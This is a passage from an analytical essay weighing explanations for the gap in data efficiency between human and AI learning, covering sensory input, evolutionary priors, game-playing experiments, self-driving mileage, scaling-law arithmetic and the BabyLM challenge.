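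The reply is limited because blind children still have touch, hearing, movement and people who respond to them, and may learn about space and objects from these instead. LeCun suggests in passing that touch supplies about as much data as vision, in which case blindness would remove only half of the total, though he gives no measurement. Blind people also learn about the visible world from what sighted people tell them, much as a text-only model does.

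Deafblindness would be a stricter test, but Helen Keller, the best-known example, could see and hear until she was 19 months old, an age at which many children already say some words. She was nearly seven when a teacher began spelling words into her hand, and she went on to earn a university degree. Her life shows how far a person can get through touch after an early start with sight and hearing. People who are deafblind from birth are rare, and many never acquire much language. They often have other disabilities too, so it is hard to tell how much of their difficulty with language comes from the missing senses.

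So there is strong evidence that people can learn without sight, but weaker evidence that they could learn without most of their senses at once.

### Models trained on a child's view

Researchers can also study the question by training a model on what a child sees and hears, recorded by a small camera worn on the child's head. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues did this with 61 hours of video and speech from one child. They used contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar internal codes to a picture and the words that go with it, and different codes to a picture and words that don't match. The model learned to connect some words with the objects they name, without any built-in knowledge of language.

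That work used data from one child, and its method needed transcripts, which at the time existed mainly for part of that child's recordings. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used automatic transcription to get seven times as much training data, from all three children in the same collection, SAYCam.

Lin, Rust and colleagues published a harder test in *EgoBabyVLM* (May 2026). They trained two common types of vision-and-language model on BabyView, a newer collection with 863 hours of video from 31 children aged 6 to 30 months. They then gave the models more than 3,700 trials across ten tasks, two on nouns and adjectives and eight on grammar. Both types scored close to chance, even though the test words came from speech in the recordings.

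Lin and colleagues also trained the same kinds of model on a similar number of pictures with written captions, and these performed almost as well as CLIP, a model trained on a huge collection of images and text from the web. The difference came from how well the words matched the pictures, not from the amount of data. People who write captions describe what is in the picture, while parents talk about lunch or yesterday, or tell a child to stop doing something.

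To measure this, Lin and colleagues had an existing model rate how well each utterance fitted its paired image, then shuffled the pairs and rated them again. They scored the difference between the two sets of ratings from 0 to 1, where 0 means real pairs fit no better than random ones. The captions scored 0.916, instructional videos 0.193 and the children's recordings 0.012. A different rating model gave somewhat higher scores but still put the children's recordings far below the other two.

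This considerably weakens the sensory objection, which depends on children being able to tell what words mean from what they see. In these recordings they mostly can't, at least not while someone is speaking, yet children still learn the words.

The experiment doesn't show that the models learned less than a child would have from the same recordings. The 863 hours of recordings amount to only about three months of a young child's waking life, and three-month-olds don't understand sentences either. The children who wore the cameras had many more hours of experience than the cameras recorded. The experiment is better evidence that current methods depend on well-matched data than evidence for any particular ratio between human and AI data efficiency.

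Models do much better at vision alone. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) describes a network trained only on 868 hours of BabyView, or about three months of waking life. Without training for any specific task, it was competitive across a range of visual tasks with leading models that had learned from labeled examples. If children need longer than three months to reach that level, the ratio for those tasks is below 1.

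One way to help a model learn words is to clean up the data. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) used an existing video-and-text model to keep only the clips whose speech fitted the picture reasonably well. It also filtered clips by length and transcript quality, which left 138 of SAYCam's 478 hours. Using the existing model brings in knowledge from outside the child's experience, because that model had already learned what words mean.

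Children choose how they gather experience. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, point out that a toddler with a new toy can try it at random, copy another child, follow spoken instructions or imagine what else the toy might do. A model trained on a recording of what the toddler sees and hears gets the results of those choices but can't make its own. For example, it can't push a cup off a table to find out whether it will fall. Dupoux and colleagues argue that learning by watching makes it hard to tell causes from coincidences. They also concede that the usual AI methods for learning by action need very large numbers of attempts even for simple tasks, so letting models act wouldn't by itself make them data-efficient.

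### What the objection takes off the ratio

LeCun doesn't expect more sensory data to close the gap with the usual methods, even though such data is easy to get. He notes that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube about every 30 minutes, so a company could easily give a model as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake. In the same talk he says that machines learn much worse than people and animals do, and that his own attempts to train networks by having them predict video pixel by pixel mostly failed for a decade. His remedy is a new learning method, which is what Flapping Airplanes says is missing. The network would predict an abstract summary of what comes next and ignore details that nobody could predict. LeCun's way of counting would eliminate the lab's ratio, but he and the founders largely agree about the cause of the problem.

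For language and general reasoning, the objection probably reduces the ratio fairly little. Blind people learn both without the terabytes of data that the optic nerve carries, which are nearly all of what LeCun counted. Touch, sound and the company of other people must contribute something, but no one has a good measurement of how much. Adding Patel's entire sensory estimate would reduce the ratio for a 40-trillion-token model from 190,000 to between about 100 and 4,000. That reduction is likely too large, because his estimate includes the visual data that blind people do without.

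People learn physical skills such as driving or clearing a table mostly by seeing, touching and moving, so the relevant data is what they sense, not the words they have heard. The lab's range comes from counting words, so it can't be applied to robots or cars.

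## What evolution and earlier learning contribute

A teenager driving for the first time already knows that a child near the curb may run into the road. A self-driving system that starts from nothing has to learn this from data, so the teenager has the better prior. If people need little data because they have good priors, the lab's ratio may be a poor measure of how well brains learn.

### How a prior saves data

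Suppose that one of 1,024 equally likely rules is true, and that each observation gives a yes-or-no answer that eliminates half of the rules a learner still considers possible. A learner that starts with all 1,024 rules needs log2(1,024) = 10 observations to find the true one. A second learner that already knows the true rule is one of four needs only log2(4) = 2. The second learner needs a fifth as much data, even though both learn the same amount from each observation.

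The second learner's prior contains 8 bits of information and saves eight observations. A prior this short can save far more real data, because not every real observation is useful. If only one in a thousand is, the first learner needs about 10,000 observations and the second about 2,000, so the same 8 bits save about 8,000. A prior can also tell a learner where to look, which makes each observation more useful.

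A ratio as large as the lab's is much harder for a prior to produce. To reduce the data by a factor of 100,000, a prior would have to supply 99.999% of what a learner needs to know, unless it also makes the observations more useful.

People in this debate often merge two sources of human priors, evolution and what a person learned earlier in life. Of the two, only evolution can help explain the range on Flapping Airplanes' website, because that range already includes every word a person takes in from birth. Earlier learning matters for Smith's figure of "thousands", which is about new tasks.

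### What a genome can hold

The evolutionary objection is that natural selection has shaped brains for hundreds of millions of years, so a newborn is more like a pretrained model than an untrained one. Patel replies in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the genome is too small to hold a pretrained model.

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to specify, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Patel gives its size as 3GB, which is roughly what the sequence takes up if a computer stores each letter as a whole byte. The correct figure is a quarter of that, which strengthens his argument. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than 2,600 times the size of the genome.

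*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) makes a similar calculation for the human brain. Specifying one target among 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits. At 1,000 connections per neuron, the full wiring diagram would need 3.7 × 10^15 bits, more than 600,000 times what the human genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its genome has ample room to list every connection between them.

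Zador nevertheless thinks that evolution explains most of what animals can do. A genome can contain rules for making connections instead of a list of them. One short rule, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbors," is enough to wire a grid of any size. Some inherited behavior is elaborate. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

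Zador suggests that training a neural network does the work of both evolution and a lifetime of learning. On that view, a fair count of the data humans learn from would include the experience of quadrillions of ancestors, and people would no longer look data-efficient. But that experience could reach a newborn only through a 750-megabyte genome, so the dispute is about how much useful preparation the genome can hold.

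Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested this with artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They trained a network with about 600,000 parameters to read handwritten digits, and a much smaller network, with about 2,000 parameters, to act as its genome by generating the larger network's connections. A network built from this "genome" identified 94% of digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. On a harder task with color photographs, a network built from a genome 92 times smaller than itself was 76% accurate before training, compared with 89% after full training.

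So a small genome can carry a lot of skill. However, the compressed networks for photographs only had a head start and didn't learn any faster afterwards. When Shuvaev and colleagues gave a network the inherited digit-reading skill and trained it to recognize clothing, it learned slightly more slowly than a blank network, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. Inheritance helped more in another test, where a network inherited only its early layers from the photograph task and then learned to read house numbers.

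Many of the abilities in the lab's comparison are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them specifically. Writing is about 5,000 years old and computer programming less than 100. An inherited skill like burrowing doesn't help with either, so whatever evolution contributed to them must be fairly general.

Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscientist who runs Convergent Research, suspects that evolution built many specific loss functions into the brain, which switch on in different parts of it at different ages and together work like a curriculum. In an interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he said that AI researchers, by contrast, like mathematically simple loss functions, such as the one for predicting the next token. The brain's loss functions could be compact, because Patel compared each one to a line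 of computer code, and a thousand lines take up almost no space.

Marblestone used spiders to explain how a crude inherited signal could guide sophisticated learning. Older parts of the brain may make a baby flinch when something small and dark moves quickly toward it. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch, using everything the person knows about the world. Eventually the words "there's a spider on your back" are enough to trigger the flinch, even though the reaction evolved long before English existed. Marblestone's evidence is that the older regions contain many more specialized types of cell than the cortex, as one would expect if genes wire up many separate reactions there. That is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the reactions reduce the amount of data people need, and he called the idea a "personal hunch".

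The theory behind the spider example comes from Steven Byrnes. But according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Byrnes seems to doubt that reward functions explain much of the gap between brains and language models. He attributes most of the gap to a learning method that nobody has discovered yet.

If evolution mainly supplied learning rules and loss functions, the evolutionary objection does little to weaken Flapping Airplanes' case, because the lab is trying to find things of that sort. The size of the genome is mildly encouraging, since it limits how complicated the inherited part of the answer can be, but a short answer can still be hard to find.

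The objection would be stronger if the genome mostly supplied knowledge about the world, such as what a face looks like or how solid objects move, because a good learning method without that knowledge might need far more data than a child does. Newborns can tell faces apart, so people inherit some such knowledge, but nobody has measured how much data it saves.

### What players know before a game starts

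The combined effect of inherited and learned priors is easier to measure, by preventing people from using them. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) did this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* with a simple platform game. The player has to climb ladders, avoid spikes and a hostile pink creature, pick up a key and reach a door. Players were told only to finish quickly and that the arrow keys were the controls.

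Dubey and colleagues then made versions that removed or reversed familiar cues while keeping the same layout and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version.

| What players could no longer rely on | Average time to finish, in minutes |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original game) | 1.8 |
| Gravity pulling toward the bottom of the screen | About 3 |
| Arrow keys working in the usual directions | About 3 |
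| Climbing a ladder by just pressing "up" | 3.6 |
| Recognizable pictures of objects | 4.3 |
| Seeing which surfaces can be walked on or climbed | 4.7 |
| Pictures meaning what they seem to (dangers looked like coins and ice cream) | 6.1 |
| Similar-looking platforms and ladders behaving alike | 7.6 |
| Objects standing out from their surroundings | 7.7 |
| All of the visual cues about objects at once | 20 |

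The versions that took 7.6 and 7.7 minutes also lacked some of the cues missing from easier versions. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When plain colored blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of the 120 players did. Without any of the visual cues, people wandered almost at random and died 40 times on average, up from 3.3. Many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25, and the 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty.

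Dubey and colleagues compared people with a machine on a smaller game, because the main one was too hard for the reinforcement learning programs of the time. People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when new graphics hid what things were. A program that received extra reward for exploring needed about 4 million with either set of graphics. That is about 1,300 times as many as people needed with the original graphics and about 600 times as many with the new ones. If removing every visual cue slowed people 11-fold, as it did in the main game, the ratio would fall to roughly 120.

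That rough estimate leaves a gap of two orders of magnitude, but we can't attribute all of it to a better learning method. Even in the hardest version, players knew that things fall, that pressing "left" moves a character left, and that games have goals. Dubey and colleagues also built a version with reversed gravity and scrambled controls. Although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times, they found this one extremely hard.

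The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of evolution from those of earlier learning. Players learned about keys and ladders during their lives, but the cues that mattered most were more basic, and infants show some grasp of them early. Babies treat objects as connected wholes by about two months and group similar things at three to five months, but they start to recognize particular objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. The most useful priors may be partly inherited, or babies may learn them very fast.

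Priors can also make people perform worse. In another game, 30 players saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal, and walked straight to her. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space around her. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, ran the opposite experiment by giving a machine human-like priors. Their program, EMPA, assumes that a game consists of objects of various kinds, that some may chase or flee, that objects affect one another only on contact, and that a game ends when some kind of object runs out. Even with only 10 kinds of object, these assumptions allow more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible games. By the arithmetic above, about 125 perfect yes-or-no observations would be enough to identify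 one.

EMPA and 300 people played 90 games in which every object was a plain colored block. The measure of learning efficiency combined how many levels a player won with how few actions it took. On 79 of the games, EMPA's efficiency was between a tenth and ten times that of people. Double DQN, a standard reinforcement learning program without EMPA's assumptions, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Tsividis and colleagues estimated that human-like abilities could make such programs a thousand times more efficient, the same gain that Flapping Airplanes is looking for.

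Priors alone don't explain the result. EMPA also looks for informative experiments, such as touching an object it hasn't touched before, and it plans ahead using its theory of the game. When the researchers replaced this exploration with mostly random moves, the program failed badly at many games. EMPA also had considerable help. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of having to find them in an image, and its assumptions came from the same description language in which the games were written, an advantage it wouldn't have in the real world. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work where the assumptions fit less well.

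### Learning to drive

A teenager needs about 20 to 30 hours of practice to learn to drive, while self-driving cars have driven millions of miles. In October 2026, the chief executive of Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, said that Waymo's cars had driven more than 300 million miles autonomously (观点新媒体, *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里*, 2026). Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles while supervising its Full Self-Driving software (*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*). Tesla's robotaxis have driven about 10 million miles, which may include supervised trips (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

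Waymo's 300 million miles take 10 million hours at an average of 30 miles an hour. That is 330,000 to 500,000 times the teenager's practice, which is within the lab's range, but only about 110 times the teenager's 93,000 or so waking hours since birth. At the same speed, Tesla's 10 billion miles take about 3,600 times the teenager's waking hours. Patel's estimate of at least 1,000 to 10,000 times fits Tesla, but it is too high for Waymo unless we count the billions of simulated miles on which Waymo has trained its software.

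Even 110 may be too high, because a company's total mileage includes more driving than its cars needed to learn. Waymo had driven about 20 million miles by January 2020, and later that year it opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. Driving that far takes about seven times as many hours as the teenager has been awake. Most of Waymo's miles since then come from running and expanding a taxi business with cars that could already drive.

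The two learners don't reach the same level either. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) cites company safety data as evidence that its cars already make roads safer, whereas newly licensed teenagers are among the most dangerous drivers. But the teenager can drive in an unfamiliar town without special preparation, while Waymo has expanded city by city.

Part of the remaining gap may come from the size of the network in the car. A company can train in a data center, but the network that steers has to fit on the car's own computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, which would hold about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each if nothing else needed space. Small networks generally need more examples than large ones to reach the same level, and *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* says this is probably a main reason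 why self-driving needs so much data. It also notes that Waymo and Tesla already train their software in learned simulators, so a lack of simulated practice can't be the explanation.

Byrnes accepts that comparing 30 hours of driving lessons with all the data Waymo has collected is unfair, but he argues that machines would fail a fair comparison too. In his version, a general learning program would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, playing Minecraft, watching YouTube and reading books, and then get 30 hours of driving practice with minimal instruction. Byrnes says that no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, somebody would surely have used it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

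The post's author replied that some ideas are still missing, especially about how to train a world model that keeps learning and applies what it learns in new places. But the author doubted that this approach would be easier, partly because the network might be too big for a car. The author also gave a 60% chance that an existing kind of algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, if it used a network more than 1,000 times too large for Tesla's current hardware.

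I think Byrnes has the stronger argument about what machines can do now. Two years of driving is still hundreds of times more than 30 hours, and a network too big to run in a car could still drive in a simulator. But he infers a lot from what nobody has done. Companies that want to sell rides have little reason to spend 18 simulated years training a driver when they can collect data from millions of miles of driving instead.

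### The data needed for each new skill

Priors could explain why a model needs so much data to learn its first skills, but Patel's strongest reply is that they don't explain why it still needs so much to learn another. Even if the trillions of tokens in pretraining only make up for what evolution gave people, a pretrained model should then learn like an educated adult, or if anything faster, because it has read far more than any adult.

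AI companies keep buying expert work for one skill after another. Patel points to job listings for people who turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers who write realistic securities filings, and consultants who write sample market research. The industry that supplies this material earns billions of dollars a year. Reinforcement learning doesn't remove the need for experts' examples, because a model can only learn from its successes if it sometimes succeeds, and the examples get it to that point.

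This is good evidence that today's post-training is inefficient, but it doesn't give a ratio, since companies may buy more data than their models need to match a trained employee. A company that sells one model to millions of customers can afford small improvements, and it may want the model to handle rare cases that most employees never see. Patel himself notes that developers can spread the cost of training over billions of uses.

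The other answer is that pretrained models sometimes learn new things very quickly, through in-context learning. They can often pick up a notation from one example, use unfamiliar software after reading its documentation once, or follow a codebase's conventions within a session.

A benchmark called ARC-AGI-3 is a much stricter test. Chollet (2026) describes it as a set of new, abstract games that have no instructions, rely on basic ideas such as objects, and avoid language and outside knowledge. Players have to work out the rules and the goal. People could solve all of the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

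Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the games' levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The median for each level covers only the people who completed it, from a pool of about 500 members of the public. Counting only experience with the new game, the model therefore needed less than people did on these levels, which puts the ratio below 1.

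This differs greatly from the experiments by Dubey, Tsividis and their colleagues, in which learning programs without human-like priors needed hundreds or thousands of times more experience than people. Unlike EMPA, Astra didn't need researchers to write its assumptions in the same language as the games. Its performance makes it hard to argue that neural networks are always thousands of times worse than people at learning new tasks, as Smith's remark at the launch might suggest.

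Smith may still be right about many jobs. ARC Prize says that its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the real world. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on similar games, in which case some of the data for this skill came earlier. Astra's best score was 99.9% when the testing software preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, but 62.7% when it had to rely on notes it had saved.

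The games also don't test whether the learning lasts. A company could check this by giving a new employee and a pretrained model the same manual and 50 corrected examples, then testing both a week later without the examples.

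## Whether the brain's size explains the gap

Sensory experience and priors probably account for only part of the gap between people and models. The remaining rival explanation is the brain's size. Large networks generally need less data than small ones, and the brain has far more connections than any current model has parameters. If that difference were big enough, size alone might explain why people learn from so little data, and AI developers would then need bigger models rather than a better method.

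The first half of this hypothesis has good support. When a large and a small model are trained on the same text, the large one's loss usually falls more per token. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on gwern.net, calls this one of the most universal findings about neural networks. It also holds in post-training. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach mathematical reasoning to models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. The larger models reached a lower loss with the same data, although the gains began to shrink above 32 billion parameters.

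### Synapses and parameters

Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* compares 100 trillion synapses in the brain with about 5 trillion parameters in a leading model. Another common figure for the brain is 150 trillion synapses, and AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* gives a range of 180 to 320 trillion. The number of neurons is also uncertain, and Goriely's *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024) argues that it could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. Researchers often estimate the number of synapses by multiplying the number of neurons by an average number of synapses per neuron, so this range alone could change the total by a factor of 1.6.

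Most leading AI companies don't publish the size of their models. In August 2026, TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* put Kimi K3, a Chinese model, at 2.8 trillion parameters and reported a rumor that OpenAI's GPT-6 has 10 trillion. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, a brain with 150 trillion synapses would be 15 times the size of a 10-trillion-parameter model.

A synapse might do much more than that. In 2021, David Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial neural network five to eight layers deep to imitate the electrical behavior of a single neuron from the cortex. But imitating a cell in detail may take a far more complex model than reproducing only its useful work. Byrnes gives the example of a transistor, which has 22 parameters in a realistic physical model but works in a computer as just an on-off switch.

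A synapse might also do less than a parameter. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 0.1% of the brain's synapse count, yet it could write passably about more subjects than most people can. Some children lose half their brain to surgery and still develop remarkably well. An artificial vision network can use the same few parameters to detect edges everywhere in an image, while the brain needs separate connections for each part of the visual field.

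### The formula

To find out how much data a larger network saves, we need a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and its amount of training data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

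L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the model's loss at the end of training.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. A sets its size, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the network grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. B and β play the same roles for data.

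People call this the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their conclusions. Their published constants include α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that these constants fit the data poorly. They recovered 240 of the original results from a published chart by reading the position and color of each dot, then refitted the formula. The original fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding had made the errors worse. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

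With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.82 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. Adding parameters can remove at most the 0.081. A Chinchilla of unlimited size could therefore have a data term of 0.156 instead of 0.075 and still reach the same loss. It would need about 190 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, but 190 billion is still around 900 times the 210 million words a person would take in by age 18 at Patel's hourly rate.

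### The most that size can save

The same reasoning gives a general result for compute-optimal models, whose developers divided their computing budget between parameters and data to get the lowest loss.

1. The budget is roughly proportional to N × D, so making the network 1% larger means using about 1% less text. The larger network lowers the size term by α percent, and the missing text raises the data term by β percent. At the best division these two changes cancel out, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
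2. The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together equal (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
3. Now let N grow without limit, so that the size term disappears. To keep the same loss with a smaller amount of data, D′, the data term alone has to equal the old total: B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
4. Solving for the saving gives D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

The original constants give a factor of 1.82 to the power 3.57, or about 8.5, and the corrected constants give about 7.1. Even an infinitely large network would still need about an eighth of the data.

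The brain is finite, so making the network m times larger shrinks the size term but doesn't eliminate it. The data saving is then [1 + (β/α)(1 − m^(−α))]^(1/β).

| How much larger the network becomes | Data saved, original constants | Data saved, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 15 times (150 trillion synapses against 10 trillion parameters) | 4.2 times | 3.9 times |
| 100 times | 6.0 times | 5.3 times |
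| 15,000 times (the brain, if a synapse is worth 1,000 parameters) | 8.0 times | 6.8 times |
| Without limit | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |

If the formula is right, it hardly matters how many parameters a synapse is worth. Counting each synapse as 1,000 parameters instead of one only doubles the saving in data.

Patel reaches a limit of about 10. Because he puts the human advantage at thousands to millions, he concludes that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether". The ratios calculated earlier from the words that people hear and read were 70,000 to 1,000,000, and dividing them by 8.5 still leaves about 8,000 to 120,000.

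A simpler argument doesn't need the formula. By definition, a compute-optimal model reaches its loss with the least possible compute. If a network 15 times larger reached the same loss on less than a fifteenth of the text, it would use less compute, which is a contradiction. So as long as the method stays the same and compute is proportional to N × D, 15 times more parameters can't reduce the data needed by more than a factor of 15.

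### Testing the limit

Both arguments start from a compute-optimal model, but many models are far from compute-optimal, especially small ones, which are trained on extra text because they are cheap to run. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter and Meta's Llama 3 8B on about 1,875, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A model like Llama 3 8B would benefit a lot from more parameters. By the corrected formula, a version with 150 trillion parameters could match its loss with about 98 billion tokens instead of 15 trillion, roughly 150 times fewer.

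So Patel's factor of 10 is too low for small models trained on very large corpora, and part of these models' apparent inefficiency comes from a business decision. But 98 billion tokens is still more than 400 times what a person hears and reads.

The formula also assumes that size and data affect the loss independently, which isn't quite true. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it makes errors of several percent when a model is very large for its data or very small for it. They got better predictions from a formula that raises the two terms together to a power, k:

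L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

This changes the predicted loss and the fitted values of α and β, but the algebra above still holds because two models still have the same loss whenever the sums inside the brackets are equal. On two large sets of training runs, the new values give maximum savings of about 7.7 and 2.7 times, compared with about 14 and 8 times when the older formula is fitted to the same runs.

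Patel claims that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, and these fits support him. The saving can never exceed e^(1/α), whatever β is, and with α at 0.34 that limit is about 19. For a saving of 100,000, α would have to be below 0.087, and then a network ten times larger would reduce the size term by only about 18%. A brain 15 times larger than today's models would therefore get little of the benefit.

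A more serious objection is that nobody has tested the formula at anything close to the brain's size and amount of data. The models of Hoffmann and colleagues had up to about 16 billion parameters and read 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The brain has about 9,000 times more synapses than the largest of these models had parameters, and a person takes in about a twenty-fourth as many words as the fewest tokens any of the models read. A person therefore takes in one word for every 700,000 synapses. If we put the brain's numbers into the corrected formula anyway, it predicts a loss of 3.7, far worse than Chinchilla's 1.97, and almost all of the excess comes from the shortage of data.

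The original experiments came closest to this in a handful of runs with less than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left five of these out of their main fit because the formula described them badly. Some had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar computing budgets. High losses are the opposite of what would support the size hypothesis, but Besiroglu and colleagues couldn't explain them, and the developers may just have trained these models badly.

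*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the original advice about how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data. But that advice concerns models in which the two are well balanced, so it is of little use for understanding networks that are very large relative to their data.

All of the original models were also trained on each piece of text at most once. This makes sense when text is plentiful, but a learner with little text has reason to study it repeatedly, and a large network may gain more from the repetition. The formula can't represent this, since D counts only the tokens the model processes.

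Finally, a scaling law describes one training method, and a better method can change the law. For example, in 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that a developer with ten times more compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow by about the same factor. The results differed partly because Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for adjusting the parameters in every run, which put runs on less text at a disadvantage. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues tuned their training method for limited text and measured an α of about 1.02, three times the usual value.

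So the limit of about 8 applies to making models larger while training them in the standard way. We can't infer from it how little data a very large network would need with a training method designed for it.

### Size combined with a different method

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes the boldest version of the size hypothesis. In this version, the brain is extremely overparameterized, meaning it has far more connections than it needs to fit its experience, and it learns in large, rough steps from a small but varied set of examples. Such a network would perform poorly for most of its training and remember few details, but would eventually find general rules that a smaller network misses. This would explain why people forget almost everything they read but cope well with unfamiliar situations, while language models can recite whole pages but still make silly mistakes.

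The essay calls its proposal speculative and suggests testing it by training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, with unusually large adjustments to the parameters, and then seeing how they handle arithmetic and deliberately misleading images. Until someone runs this test, the main evidence for the proposal is that it would explain several puzzles at once, though more than one idea can usually do that. The scaling law doesn't refute the proposal, because it changes the training method as well as the model's size.

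The LessWrong author who claims that most of the gap disappears on inspection gives size a more modest role, as one of several causes. AI companies have had plenty of text and limited computing power, so they have built fairly small networks and trained them on enormous amounts of text. For evolution, the constraints were reversed. A lifetime contains only so much experience, but a larger brain only requires more energy, so it made sense to grow a huge network and learn as much as possible from each experience. The author also lists priors, sensory data and planning with a world model as causes, and thinks that together with size they are enough to explain the gap.

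Brain size and other causes could together explain the gap, because the effects of separate causes multiply. For a model trained on 40 trillion tokens, the gap is a factor of 190,000. If size accounts for a factor of 8.5, about 22,000 remains, and three other causes would each have to contribute a factor of about 28. None of these factors is absurd, but nobody has measured them for language, and they may overlap, since a good world model is itself a kind of prior.

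Byrnes doesn't believe that the brain is something like a giant language model, though he accepts that it could be in principle. He points out that people keep learning throughout their lives, plan using a model of the world, and don't learn by imitation in the direct way that a language model does in pretraining. The circuits of the cortex also look nothing like the layers of a language model. He has further reasons from neuroscience that he prefers not to discuss publicly.

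These differences are real, but they aren't necessarily why humans need less data. Byrnes's case is strongest for planning and continual learning, where it is easy to see how the difference could save data. The LessWrong author agrees with him that language models lack both in the form that people have them. They disagree mostly about whether researchers already know roughly what to build.

The size hypothesis undermines Flapping Airplanes' view that a new training method is needed only if a bigger model with standard training would learn as data-efficiently as a person, which the scaling evidence makes unlikely. If size helps mainly in combination with a different training method, the founders are still right that a method is missing, but that method might work only in networks much larger than a young lab can afford to train.

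## What language models learn from limited text

The ratios calculated so far compare how much text people and models happen to receive. Researchers can also train a model on about as much text as a child hears and measure how good it gets. If ordinary methods brought such a model close to human ability, most of the trillions of tokens used in pretraining would be unnecessary, and the lab's ratio would mainly reflect how much text AI companies choose to use. The founders have a better case that current methods are missing something if even the best of them fall far short.

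### The BabyLM Challenge

BabyLM, a contest that limits models to 10 million or 100 million words of training text, has run every year since 2023. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, which drew 32 models.

The organizers supply a corpus, though entrants may use their own text. The 100-million-word version has about 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from movie subtitles, 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia and 9 million from conversations. Since 2025, a model may go through its text at most ten times. In the 2024 round, models kept improving with more passes, which favored teams with more computing power.

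BLiMP, the main grammar test, consists of pairs like "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. EWoK and COMPS use similar pairs to test everyday knowledge, such as what properties things have. In the entity-tracking test, a text describes someone moving objects among boxes, and the model must choose the right contents from five options. GLUE is a set of reading and inference tasks, and the model first trains on up to 10,000 labeled examples for each one.

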